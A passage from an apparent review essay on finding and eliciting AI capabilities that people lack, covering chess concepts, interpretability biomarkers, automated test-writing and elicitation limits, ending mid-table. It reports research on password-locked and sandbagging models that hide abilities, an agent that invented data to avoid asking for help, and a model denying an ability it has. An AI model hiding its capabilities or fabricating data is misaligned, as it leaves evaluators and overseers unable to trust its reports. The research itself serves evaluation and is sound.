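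In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only difference was that the black pawn had moved one square, which weakened the protection of Black's king. White could then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose with the pawn on its original square.

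| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). The article gives the fourth player's gain as 6%, apparently because the calculation doesn't account for this player having one fewer puzzle in the last phase.

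Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But a standard error calculated the usual way can't be that small. The least spread-out changes that fit these counts and the average are five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one, three zeros and two losses of one. Their standard deviation is 1.14, and dividing by √13 gives a standard error of 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. Chance alone would rarely produce that, but the evidence is much weaker than the reported standard error implies.

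#### Learning or practice?

The study had no control group. Its results support the claim that top players find more of AlphaZero's moves after studying its solutions, but they do not show that the players learned the particular concepts.

Practice with this kind of puzzle might explain some of the gain. After seeing a dozen solutions, a player may have realised that the answer was often a quiet or strange-looking move and started looking for such moves in every puzzle. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with world-class players, who routinely look for non-obvious ideas. That is reasonable, but even these players missed three-quarters of the puzzles at first, so they could still have learned what kind of answer to expect.

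The puzzles may also have differed in difficulty between phases. Dividing the puzzles at random evens this out on average, but with four puzzles per concept, differences can easily remain. The largest gain came from the player who started with no correct answers and so could only improve or stay the same.

The study had no control group of grandmasters who studied the same number of AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then took the same final test. The team made this comparison with the student networks, but without it for the grandmasters, we can't separate the effect of learning a concept from that of studying AlphaZero's moves in general. Delavari's study, which taught ophthalmologists to see part of the sex difference in retinas, also lacked an untrained comparison group. But its participants began at chance on a task that few people would learn just by repeating it, whereas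 the grandmasters already knew how to solve chess puzzles.

The players' comments suggest they found some of the ideas unfamiliar. They called moves "something new" and "not natural", and one found an idea "hard to spot" even after seeing the solution. Schut and colleagues could describe the individual plans in familiar terms, such as provoking a weakness or sacrificing material for a long-term advantage, but they had more trouble explaining why several puzzles were examples of the same concept. They suspect that AlphaZero often combines known ideas in positions where people would not think to use them. If so, the players already knew at least some of the ideas in the concept and needed to learn when to combine them.

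### A possible Alzheimer's marker in blood

Researchers have begun to look for facts about the world in the internal states of scientific models. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes one such attempt. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, worked with Prima Mente, which builds models for biology. Prima Mente had trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA sequences and the chemical marks attached to them. It reported in *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* that the model could help detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA that cells release into the blood.

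Earlier Alzheimer's research had concentrated on the chemical marks, and Goodfire expected them to matter most. Probes showed that Pleiades encoded both the marks and the length of each fragment. To find out which influenced the diagnosis, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal numbers into separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

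The team then tested fragment length without Pleiades. They computed 2,478 measurements of fragment lengths in different parts of the genome, selected 11 that were consistently informative, and combined them in a simple weighted formula. They trained it on data from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and tested it on 25 people from another study. The two groups differed in age, how they were diagnosed and how their blood was processed.

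| Information used | AUC in the 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Chemical marks | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

This is external validation, which many of the medical studies in earlier sections lacked. But 25 people are too few to measure accuracy precisely. For fragment length, the interval runs from slightly better than guessing to nearly perfect, and it overlaps heavily with the intervals for the two older kinds of marker. Goodfire's claim that fragment length generalises better may be true, but this test can't establish it.

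The full formula did not detect Parkinson's disease in another dataset (AUC 0.51), so it does not seem to respond to brain disease in general. As Goodfire acknowledges, the signal could still come from a confounder. The same confounder could be present in both groups.

Fragment length is therefore a promising lead but not yet an established marker. Biologists already use it in research on detecting cancer. The model gave researchers a reason to look at it in Alzheimer's disease, where few people had. Anyone with the sequencing data can now measure it without the model.

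#### When the features describe only the model

Similar searches elsewhere have had mixed results. A feature in the genome model Evo 2 seemed to mark prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for such models, showed that the feature responded clearly to prophages in some genomes but gave noisy or misplaced signals in others. A researcher who checked only the genomes with clear responses would have given the feature too simple a label.

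A feature can also reflect a correlation without revealing its cause. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) examined models of gene activity. Researchers had hoped these models would reveal which genes control others. Attention, the part of the model that links genes, mostly reflected which genes tend to be active together, which can happen because a third gene controls both.

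*From Observation to Insight* (2026) draws the general lesson that interpretability research is about "interpreting the *model*, not the *world*." A feature may accurately show what a network responds to, but the network may be responding to a quirk of its data. Researchers then have to test the idea on the world, as Goodfire began to do with its second group of patients. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) have automated much of the work that comes before testing for clinical data, including extracting features from models, translating them into medical concepts and assessing their scientific value. This could produce many more ideas, so testing them may become the slower part.

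### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without names for them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people will generally need new words for concepts that machines have and people lack.

Their first reason is that familiar words can mislead. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the unit responds to what people mean by sentiment, but it may differ in ways nobody has examined. A new word would remind researchers to check. Their second reason is convenience. Chess players can discuss a "fork" or a "pin" without describing the arrangement of pieces every time, and they can combine these words to express more complicated ideas.

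Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in existing words may often stand in for a missing word, but they think this is too cumbersome for regular use. They also doubt that machine and human concepts will converge as models improve, because they think models with superhuman abilities will probably have more concepts that people lack. They cite the chess study as proof that such concepts are "alien, but learnable", but a study of four players without a control group is too weak to support that claim.

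They also tried to create such words by adding them to the vocabulary of Gemma, a small Google model, and training only the list of numbers that represents each one. One word was meant to capture what Gemma scores as a good answer. They had Gemma score its own answers and trained the word on the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for answers that were extremely "not good". Many of the lowest-scoring answers were refusals, so the word may capture little more than whether the model answers at all.

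#### Asking the model what a word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, extended the idea by asking the model to explain its new words. They trained one word on single-sentence answers, then asked Gemma for synonyms. One was "lack", which seemed unrelated to brevity. But when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, the median fell from 37 sentences to four.

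The researchers call such words "machine-only synonyms". A person could read the word "lack" in the request and not know its effect. The team found the effect by putting the word into a prompt and measuring the answers. This test works even if the model's explanation makes no sense to people. Both models come from the same company, so this example does not show that "lack" has the same effect on models in general.

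The team used the same test on seven concepts, including flattery, long answers and wrong answers. They measured how far each prompt moved the model from its normal behaviour toward the behaviour in the training examples. The new words moved it 92% of the way on average. Gemma's longer explanations of those words in ordinary English moved it 83% of the way, and its first synonym moved it 25%.

This result gives some support to the view that existing words are enough if one uses plenty of them. But people had chosen all seven concepts and could already describe them, so the experiment can't show how well explanations would work for a concept that people lack. One of the seven was overuse of the word "like". The new word covered the whole distance for that concept, while Gemma's explanation covered only 32%, so even a simple habit can be hard for a model to put into words.

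### Concepts with no short description

A more serious objection is that some useful features may have no compact description that people could understand. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls these "alien concepts", which a model has but nobody can effectively translate into human terms. If a model relies heavily on such concepts, attempts to explain it will fail however good the tools are. The paper conjectures that models contain few or no alien concepts vital to their behaviour, and presents this as an assumption the field depends on, not a finding.

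The conjecture could fail for the retinal networks. If a network identifies sex by adding up more than a hundred slight differences, a person might understand each difference and still be unable to add them up by eye. Naming the total would let people talk about it without helping them see it. Hewitt and colleagues recognise that referring to a concept is different from understanding it. They suggest concentrating on concepts just beyond what people already know, which is one reason the chess study recruited world champions.

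The chess study can't show how common alien concepts are, because its filters selected for ideas that a network could learn from a small set of examples. The search also covered only concepts that a short list of weights can represent. Nobody tried to teach grandmasters the 97.6% of candidates that failed the teaching test. Those candidates may include ideas that are hard to learn, as well as trivial ideas and artifacts of the method.

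## Automated search for abilities nobody has listed

AlphaZero only plays board games, so its researchers knew where to look. A general model can do thousands of things, and people have discovered some of its odder abilities by chance. For example, writers noticed that GPT-4's base model could name them. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) tried to automate the search for abilities by having one language model write tests for another.

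### A model that writes tests

Lu and colleagues call the model that writes the tests the scientist and the model that takes them the subject. One model can fill both roles. The search begins with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating "Hello, world!", and then goes through the same steps thousands of times:

1. The scientist receives a task that the subject has solved, with summaries of other tasks from the archive. It writes a new "task family", a short program containing two tasks, the instructions and a scoring rule.
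2. The subject attempts the tasks. The scientist receives the result and can revise the family, for example to fix a mistake or change the difficulty.
3. OpenAI's GPT-4o compares the family with its five nearest neighbours in the archive and decides whether it is "interestingly new".
4. New families join the archive, where they can prompt further proposals. The search logs a family as a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and as a failure if it consistently fails.

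If a task has one right answer, the scoring rule compares text. For open-ended tasks, such as writing a story, GPT-4o scores the response.

With GPT-4o in every role, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new families. A clustering program sorted them into 25 groups, from musical notation to contract drafting. The search cost $450, or about 34 cents per family kept. About a fifth of proposals still passed the novelty filter at the end. This suggests the search had not run out of new tasks, though the filter may also have been lenient.

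The results depend heavily on which model acts as the scientist. When Lu and colleagues gave that role to Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model, the search kept 2,873 families in 46 groups, nine of which had "quantum" in their names. The subject was still GPT-4o, so the difference reflects what Sonnet tends to write about. Lu and colleagues suggest combining several scientists.

### Surprises, and who recognises them

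The archive keeps new tasks, which may not be surprising. Lu and colleagues first asked crowd workers to identify the surprising ones, but the workers marked about 37% of the tasks, too many to be useful. The researchers then had the model choose, but its choices did not match their own, so they picked the examples by hand.

Some of these are clear failures. When asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12. It also gave eight symbols when asked for the next three in a pattern.

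Other examples are doubtful. In one listed failure, GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in place, but a program that followed the steps literally would do the same, because the second step had changed "dog" to "Dog".

In one of the surprising successes, GPT-4o described a solid object from three flat views. The front view is seven units tall and the side view five, so no object fits both. GPT-4o described a plain pyramid, and the judge accepted this although both views show a block underneath. Another success was a logic puzzle about five neighbours. Lu and colleagues describe it as a new variant with 17 clues that they could not find online, but the version in their appendix is the classic 15-clue puzzle about who owns the zebra, which a magazine printed in 1962. GPT-4o had very probably seen it in training.

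Lu and colleagues also asked people to check the tasks and the scores. The raters considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The agreement between the automatic scores and the raters, measured by F1, was 0.86:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the answers passed by the judge that people also accepted, and R is the share of the answers accepted by people that the judge passed. If people accepted 75% of the answers, a judge that passed everything would have P = 0.75 and R = 1, and its F1 would also be 0.86. GPT-4o's success rates across the 25 groups work out to about 89% overall, so failures were rare and F1 says little about how well the judge detected them. (An appendix calls the scores "class-balanced", so the team may have corrected for this.)

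The judge was also least reliable on hard tasks. As tasks became harder, the success rate measured by people fell steeply, while the rate measured by the judge barely changed. This is a problem for finding surprising abilities, which are most likely to show up on hard tasks.

### Testing where the uncertainty is greatest

*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) also uses a scientist model, but its method, active learning for capability evaluation (ACE), is mainly a way to run fewer tests. The scientist first divides a subject area into skills and describes each in words. Another program turns each description into a point on a map, with similar descriptions close together. ACE tests the subject model on a few skills and predicts its scores on the rest with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain each prediction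 is.

The method assumes that scores change smoothly across the map. For example, a model that is good at linear equations is probably good at factoring too. In the simplest case, with one tested skill and no noise, the share of the original uncertainty that remains at distance d from it is

1 − exp(−d² / ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how far a result carries. At half of ℓ, only 22% of the uncertainty remains. At twice ℓ, 98% does. ACE can choose the skill with the most remaining uncertainty, or the one whose test would most reduce uncertainty over the whole map.

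The formula does not contain the subject's score, so unless the program re-estimates ℓ, a surprising result changes the predictions nearby but does not lead the program to run more tests there. Afkanpour and colleagues mention that a rule that also favours high predicted scores would suit a search for a model's strengths.

They tried the method on mathematics, where answers are easy to check. OpenAI's o4-mini listed 78 skills in ten areas and wrote 8,529 problems. The team checked 180 of these by hand and found that o4-mini had solved 172 correctly. The automatic check accepted 159 of the 180 solutions, only one of them wrong, but rejected 14 correct ones. In the main test, the two rules for choosing the next skill reduced prediction error about equally. The second rule reduced uncertainty faster, as it is designed to do.

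The smoothness assumption suits school mathematics better than the abilities discussed here. "Identify the author of an unsigned review" is a single point on such a map, and its average score would hide the difference between well-known and obscure authors. The experiments also used a fixed list, so ACE could choose what to test next but could not add a skill that o4-mini had left out. Afkanpour and colleagues hope to let the program pick an empty spot on the map and translate it back into a description.

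### Newer searches

Much of the work in 2026 looks for failures. *ProbeAgent* (2026) generated 347 environments for AI agents, collected 1,244 failures with explanations, and produced 536 descriptions from them. One agent treated handing a task to a human as completing it. Another planned an action but never carried it out. The descriptions are more specific than ordinary categories, with 107 groups of failures under "instruction violation" alone. *ProEval* (2026) also searches for failures, and combines this with performance estimates that require fewer resources.

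*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) comes closer to open-ended discovery. Its system, AC/DC, develops tasks and models together, building new tasks on old ones and combining earlier models into new ones. But AC/DC is designed to create a varied collection of models, not to find out what an existing model can do. It also filters out gibberish and impossible tasks. Depending on how the filter works, it might discard a task that only looks impossible, as identifying a person's sex from a retinal image once did.

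*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses "capability discovery" in a much narrower sense, to mean finding out what an agent says it can do. That approach would miss an ability that a model denies having, and some users found that Claude Opus 4.8 denied being able to identify authors.

*AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark generator, may be the most relevant successor. It uses a program to write scientific tasks, each with a recipe for constructing and verifying the right answer. The program uses lessons from refining earlier tasks to write new ones. If the answer comes from data, nobody has to recognise it by looking, but a program still has to generate the question.

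Some evaluators have instead gone back to watching agents closely as they work. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it to Apple's App Store in about 45 minutes. The team suspects that its own instructions encouraged the agent to avoid asking for help, even if that meant inventing data. The team could easily have missed this if it had only scored the finished app automatically.

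### Which known abilities could these searches have found?

Lu and colleagues' search used only text, and its instructions forbade the scientist from downloading data or opening files. Every test therefore consisted of material the scientist could write itself. The table shows how this limit and the need for a competent judge apply to the abilities described so far.

| Ability | Could a scientist model write the test? | Could a judge score it? |
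|---|---|---|
| Sex from a retina, race from an X-ray | No, it needs real images | Only with patient records |
| Keys from the sound of typing | No, it needs recordings | Yes, with a log of the keys |
| Author of an unpublished text | Only if someone supplies the texts | Yes, if the authors are on file |
| Preference acquired from number lists | No, the student needs further training | Yes, by asking the student |
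| Details hidden in a generated map | No, the translator takes no written tasks | Only by testing the second translator |
| AlphaZero's chess ideas | Yes, as written positions | Only with a very strong chess program |

Author identification is the ability this search comes closest to finding. The scientist could ask "Who wrote this passage?", but it would have to quote a published passage, which tests memory, or invent one, which leaves the question with no right answer. Given a folder of unpublished texts and their authors' names, the search could have found the ability in models that answer the question, but it would have counted a refusal as a failure.

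In chess, the scientist can write down a position, but GPT-4o could not reliably judge AlphaZero's moves. A strong chess program could judge them, but the search would then show that the subject plays well without revealing the idea behind a move.

ACE faces the same obstacles. It would eventually have reached author identification if someone had put that skill on its list and supplied the texts. Its published form covers only written mathematics, so it could not have proposed any of the image or sound tasks.

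Testing whether a model can identify a person's sex from retinal photographs is easier to propose in hindsight. A scientist model could suggest it today because its training data includes articles about Poplin's result, but a model trained only on what eye specialists had written before that result probably would not have.

### Scoring a model against every recorded label

An evaluator can also search without suspecting a particular signal, by taking a collection of items with records attached, such as photographs with patient files, and scoring the model against every label in the records. With a general model, the evaluator asks about each label in turn and computes an AUC from the answers. Poplin's team did something similar on a small scale by training networks on many labels at once. Other networks have since predicted ethnicity from retinal photographs with an AUC of 0.93, and the use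 of certain classes of medicine with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.82, according to *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health*.

The drawback is that some labels will appear to work by chance. Suppose that a hospital has 200 labels and the photographs contain no information about any of them. At the usual 5% level, each useless label still has a 5% chance of passing the test, so about 10 will look like discoveries. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests:

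0.05 / 200 = 0.00025, or 0.025%

The chance of even one false discovery is then at most 5%, whether or not the labels are related to one another.

The correction also rejects real signals. In a one-sided test, a label whose true effect is three standard errors above zero passes 91% of the time at the 5% level but only 32% of the time at the 0.025% level. Getting back to 91% at the stricter level would take about 2.6 times as many patients.

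A more efficient approach is to scan all the labels on one group of patients and test only the most promising ones on another. With nine labels left to test, the significance level for each is 0.05 / 9, or about 0.56%, and the same signal passes 68% of the time if the scan selected it.

### Blood tests and photographs of the outer eye

*Discovering novel systemic biomarkers in photos of the external eye* (Babenko, Traynis and colleagues, 2022) used this two-stage design. The photographs show the front of the eye and the lids, not the retina. An earlier study, *Detection of signs of disease in external photographs of the eyes*, had found signs of diabetic eye disease and poor blood sugar control in such pictures. According to Google Research's *Detecting novel systemic biomarkers in external eye photos*, that unexpected result prompted the team to look for what else the photographs might reveal.

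Clinics in Los Angeles had taken the photographs while screening people with diabetes, and the patients' files contained blood and urine tests done for other reasons. The team turned each measurement into yes-or-no questions, such as whether haemoglobin was below 11, and trained a network on all of them together. The journal version, *A deep learning model for novel systemic biomarkers in photographs* (2023), reports a training set of 123,130 photographs of 38,398 patients.

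The team then used a separate group of patients to choose nine questions, based partly on the network's performance and partly on medical usefulness. They fixed these nine and the 0.56% level before running the network on the final test patients. To pass, the network had to beat a simple formula that used facts such as age, sex, race and years with diabetes. Without that comparison, a network that only estimated a patient's age from the photograph might have seemed to detect kidney disease.

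The table gives the preprint's AUCs for the formula and the network. The Los Angeles patients came from clinics that had supplied no training data. The Atlanta patients were military veterans, with and without diabetes.

| Finding | Los Angeles: formula | Los Angeles: network | Atlanta: formula | Atlanta: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low haemoglobin | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Much protein (albumin) in the urine | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
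| Reduced kidney function | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Few white blood cells | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Few platelets | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Low albumin in the blood | 0.64 | 0.77 | | |
| Low calcium | 0.62 | 0.71 | | |
| Raised liver enzyme (AST) | 0.56 | 0.62 | | |
| Raised thyroid-stimulating hormone | 0.59 | 0.62 | | |

Eight of the nine passed in Los Angeles, all except the thyroid hormone. (The abstract lists seven, omitting blood albumin.) Five of the eight were available in Atlanta, and only two of those passed there, haemoglobin and urine protein. Urine protein also passed in a third group, veterans with diabetes.

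For white blood cells and platelets, the network did worse than the formula in Atlanta, although both results in Los Angeles had p-values below 0.0001. A strict p-value threshold protects against chance findings, but external validation is still needed to catch signals that exist only in one population or depend on how its clinics take photographs.

For the wider scan, the preprint lists 59 combinations of measurement and cut-off for the Los Angeles patients. The network beat the formula in 46 of them at the 5% level, compared with about three expected by chance, and 35 would pass a Bonferroni correction for 59 tests. Many of these combinations overlap, since body mass index alone has four cut-offs, so the 35 results are not all separate discoveries.

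#### What the haemoglobin signal might be

The strongest result was for low haemoglobin, or anaemia. Among the 5% of Los Angeles patients with the highest scores, 44% had it, compared with 7.5% of all those tested. In Atlanta the figures were 12% and 4%.

Doctors already check for anaemia by pulling down the lower eyelid to see whether the lining is pale, so people may be able to see part of this signal. Colour clearly matters, because the network still beat the formula when the team shrank the Los Angeles photographs to 5 by 5 pixels, which leaves little except broad patches of colour. In Atlanta, performance dropped faster as the pictures shrank. The photographs there had a yellowish tint, so a network that relied on colour alone would not transfer well.

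But colour is not the whole explanation. Babenko and colleagues trained other networks on grey photographs and on photographs with everything but the iris blacked out, and these also beat the formula in Los Angeles. They do not know which features the network used or whether a person could see them.

#### Labels that do not exist

The records also limit what such a search can find. Only 1,034 of the Los Angeles test patients had a recent thyroid test on file. The network's gain in AUC over the formula was 0.033, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.028 to 0.093, so the photographs may contain a useful thyroid signal or none. The team also left out cut-offs with too few positive cases to train on, which excluded rare conditions.

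A search across records would have found that models can tell a person's sex from a retinal image and race from an X-ray. It could also find that a model can identify which keys a typist pressed or who wrote a text, if someone had recorded that information. It could not have found AlphaZero's unfamiliar chess ideas, because no database records them. Similarly, if a network could recognise a disease that doctors have not yet described, the patients' files would list them under other diagnoses or as healthy. The network might predict some of those diagnoses slightly better than chance, but an evaluator would have little reason to suspect that it had detected something new.

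## What elicitation finds and what a negative result can prove

Once someone has named an ability, an evaluator still has to get the model to show it. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute, mentions many ways to improve a model's performance after training, from carefully written prompts to external tools. These methods have repeatedly turned low scores into high ones, so a failed test may only mean that the evaluator used the wrong method.

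### Asking for the steps

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got one of the early surprising results by making a small change to the prompt. They showed language models eight solved maths problems followed by a new one. In the usual prompt, each solved problem included only the answer. In the changed prompt, each also included a few short sentences of reasoning, and the models then wrote out their own reasoning before answering. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems.

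| Model | Answer only | Steps, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | 19.7 | 63.1 |
| PaLM, 540 billion weights (Google) | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion (OpenAI) | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion (Google) | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| LaMDA, 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |

Each model had the same weights in both columns. An evaluator who used only the first prompt would have reported that the largest PaLM could solve fewer than one in five of these problems. The small models did slightly worse with the second prompt, because their reasoning was fluent but illogical.

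Wei and colleagues also checked what caused the gain. LaMDA solved 6.4% of the problems when it wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, and 6.1% when it gave its reasoning after the answer. So extra text alone did not help, and the model had to write the steps before the answer.

The result could also depend on who wrote the prompt. On a task that involved tracking a flipped coin, LaMDA scored 99.6% with one team member's examples and 71.4% with another's. When the team tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two members failed to write a prompt that worked, despite their best efforts. A third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly. Without that prompt, the team might have concluded that the model could not reverse a list.

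Developers now train models to reason in writing without being asked, so this prompt no longer reveals much, but other changes still do. In one test of computer security skills, GPT-4 Turbo completed 5% of the tasks. With new scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in several steps), the same model completed 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

Results also depend on how much work a model is allowed to do, which evaluators usually limit in tokens (words or pieces of words). The UK AI Security Institute found that models solved about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens. Until recently, a larger budget rarely changed the result, because models soon stopped making progress. Since November 2025, the institute reports, frontier models have made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. An evaluation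 that uses a token limit that was adequate in 2024 may therefore miss an ability now.

### Models with an ability known to be there

We know about these abilities because someone later found a better method. To measure how often elicitation misses an ability, researchers need models whose abilities they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid an ability on purpose by training a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. The model's score with the password showed how much there was to recover.

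Fine-tuning on a single correct example often restored most of the performance on tasks that required a long answer, such as a computer program or a worked maths solution. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because whole answers are more informative and harder to memorise. A choice among four letters carries at most two bits of information, equivalent to the answers to two yes-or-no questions, while a worked solution carries far more.

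Training on one subject also restored performance in others, even when the team had locked each subject with a different password. But training on a kind of task that had never been locked restored little performance. An evaluator therefore needs examples fairly close to the ability being tested.

Recovery fell short in three situations:

- **Examples the model could not imitate well.** In one task, the model had to explain why a piece of code was wrong. It improved quickly but stayed well below its score with the password. The gap almost disappeared when the examples came from the capable model itself.
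- **Weak examples.** When the examples came from Llama 7B, a less capable model, the locked model did better than Llama but did not reach its own full score, however many examples it received.
- **No examples, only marks.** The team also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earns a good mark. This often worked, but on hard maths problems the locked model began so badly that it found few correct answers to strengthen.

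These locks may be easier to undo than natural failures, because the team had trained each model to do the hidden task well and the lock was a simple rule. In a small experiment with models trained from the start to be locked, recovering the ability took two to four times as many examples.

Later work has mostly confirmed that fine-tuning is more dependable than prompting. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found prompting unreliable but restored full performance in their locked models by fine-tuning on one correct example. This training also raised the scores of some ordinary models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes fine-tuning on a few correct answers as the most widely adopted approach.

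### Eliciting or teaching?

If a model's score rises after fine-tuning, an evaluator can't be sure the model already had the skill, because it may have learned it during the fine-tuning. Poplin's team clearly taught its network to identify sex from photographs of the retina. If a general model succeeded after fine-tuning on ten photographs, it would be harder to tell whether it had learned the skill or already had it.

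Researchers have tried to tell whether training taught a model a new skill or brought out an existing one by measuring how many weights must be trained to get the improvement. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* trained only a few randomly chosen weights in each model. Training as few as 10 to 100 weights could close up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights, still a tiny share of the billions that such models can have. Changes to so few weights can hardly store a new skill, but they may be enough to bring out an existing one.

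*Bits That Count* measures the same thing in bits, as the amount of generalisable information a model learns during training. It reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that a few bits from a single example are sometimes enough to elicit it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) provides the mathematical groundwork.

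Training a model on a few labelled examples would be useful for finding abilities that people lack. A label of "man" or "woman" carries at most one bit, so 20 labelled retinal photographs supply at most 20 bits about which sex goes with which appearance. If a general model then identified sex accurately in new photographs, it must already have represented most of what it needed. This result would be closer to evidence of encoding than of use, because it would not show that the model ever uses the information without being trained to.

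### Lower bounds only

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) mainly argues that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. A model that fails a test might pass it with another prompt, more training or better scaffolding, and evaluators have no principled way to tell when elicitation has reached the model's limit. The paper's example is the jump from 5% to 100% in the security test.

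Even the lower bound needs some care, because a high score proves only that the model can answer correctly on the inputs tested. Further tests are needed to show whether it can do so elsewhere, or for the reason the evaluator has in mind. The pneumonia network described earlier, for example, scored well partly because it recognised hospitals. Barnett and Thiergart's statement that a completed task "conclusively establishes" the capability therefore needs qualifying.

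They also say that a failure is not strong evidence that a capability is absent. How strong it is depends on how often the method finds abilities that exist. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and r the chance that the elicitation would reveal it if so. If the test finds nothing, the probability becomes

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 50%. If r is 90%, a negative result lowers the probability to about 9%. If r is 30%, it lowers it only to about 41%. Good elicitation can therefore make a negative result quite informative, but the result is conclusive only if r is 100%.

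Nobody knows r for an ability such as identifying sex from a retinal image. Password-locked models give an estimate, but only for abilities hidden in that way. An evaluator can at least test the method on a similar task the model should manage, such as telling a left eye from a right one. If the model fails at that too, the problem may be the question or the image format.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defends a limited kind of upper bound, on how badly a particular model could score on some measure of risk in a particular setting. It calls an evaluation that produces such a bound a capability evaluation. If the model and its surroundings stay fixed, a developer can have a skilled team try to elicit the dangerous behaviour. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, probably has more people and more skill than all the lone attackers it stands in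 for, so if the team fails, those attackers probably would too.

This is compatible with Barnett and Thiergart's claim. Redwood's bound covers what certain people can get from a model under certain conditions, and rests on assumptions the developer must defend. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could, in principle, assess misuse of existing models if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities.

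The argument is weakest for the abilities in question here. Training on people's demonstrations works only if people can demonstrate the skill, and training on their ratings works only if they can recognise a good answer. Redwood's post gives the example of a model that can identify who runs an anonymous account from the style and content of its posts, something a hurried human tester would be unlikely to notice. Models may also do best with strategies that people would not choose. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts, so training them to imitate the experts could have made them worse.

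### What the evaluator can tell apart

These arguments all concern how hard the evaluator tries to draw an ability out of the model. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, asks instead how much the evaluator can distinguish. The theory describes any observer, human or machine, by which inputs it can tell apart. Inputs it cannot tell apart form a group, and the groups together are called a partition. One observer is sharper than another if it can tell apart every pair of inputs the other can, and at least one more. The central assumption is that an observer's reply depends only on the group an input falls into.

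Suppose there are only four retinal photographs:

- **a**: a healthy man
- **b**: a healthy woman
- **c**: a man with eye disease
- **d**: a woman with eye disease

The evaluator is an eye doctor who can see disease but not sex, so the doctor's groups are {a, b} and {c, d}. Mahran proposes an "echo test" for such an evaluator. The doctor sends the model a photograph, the model sends one back, and the doctor accepts it if it looks the same as the original.

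| Model | Its groups | Result |
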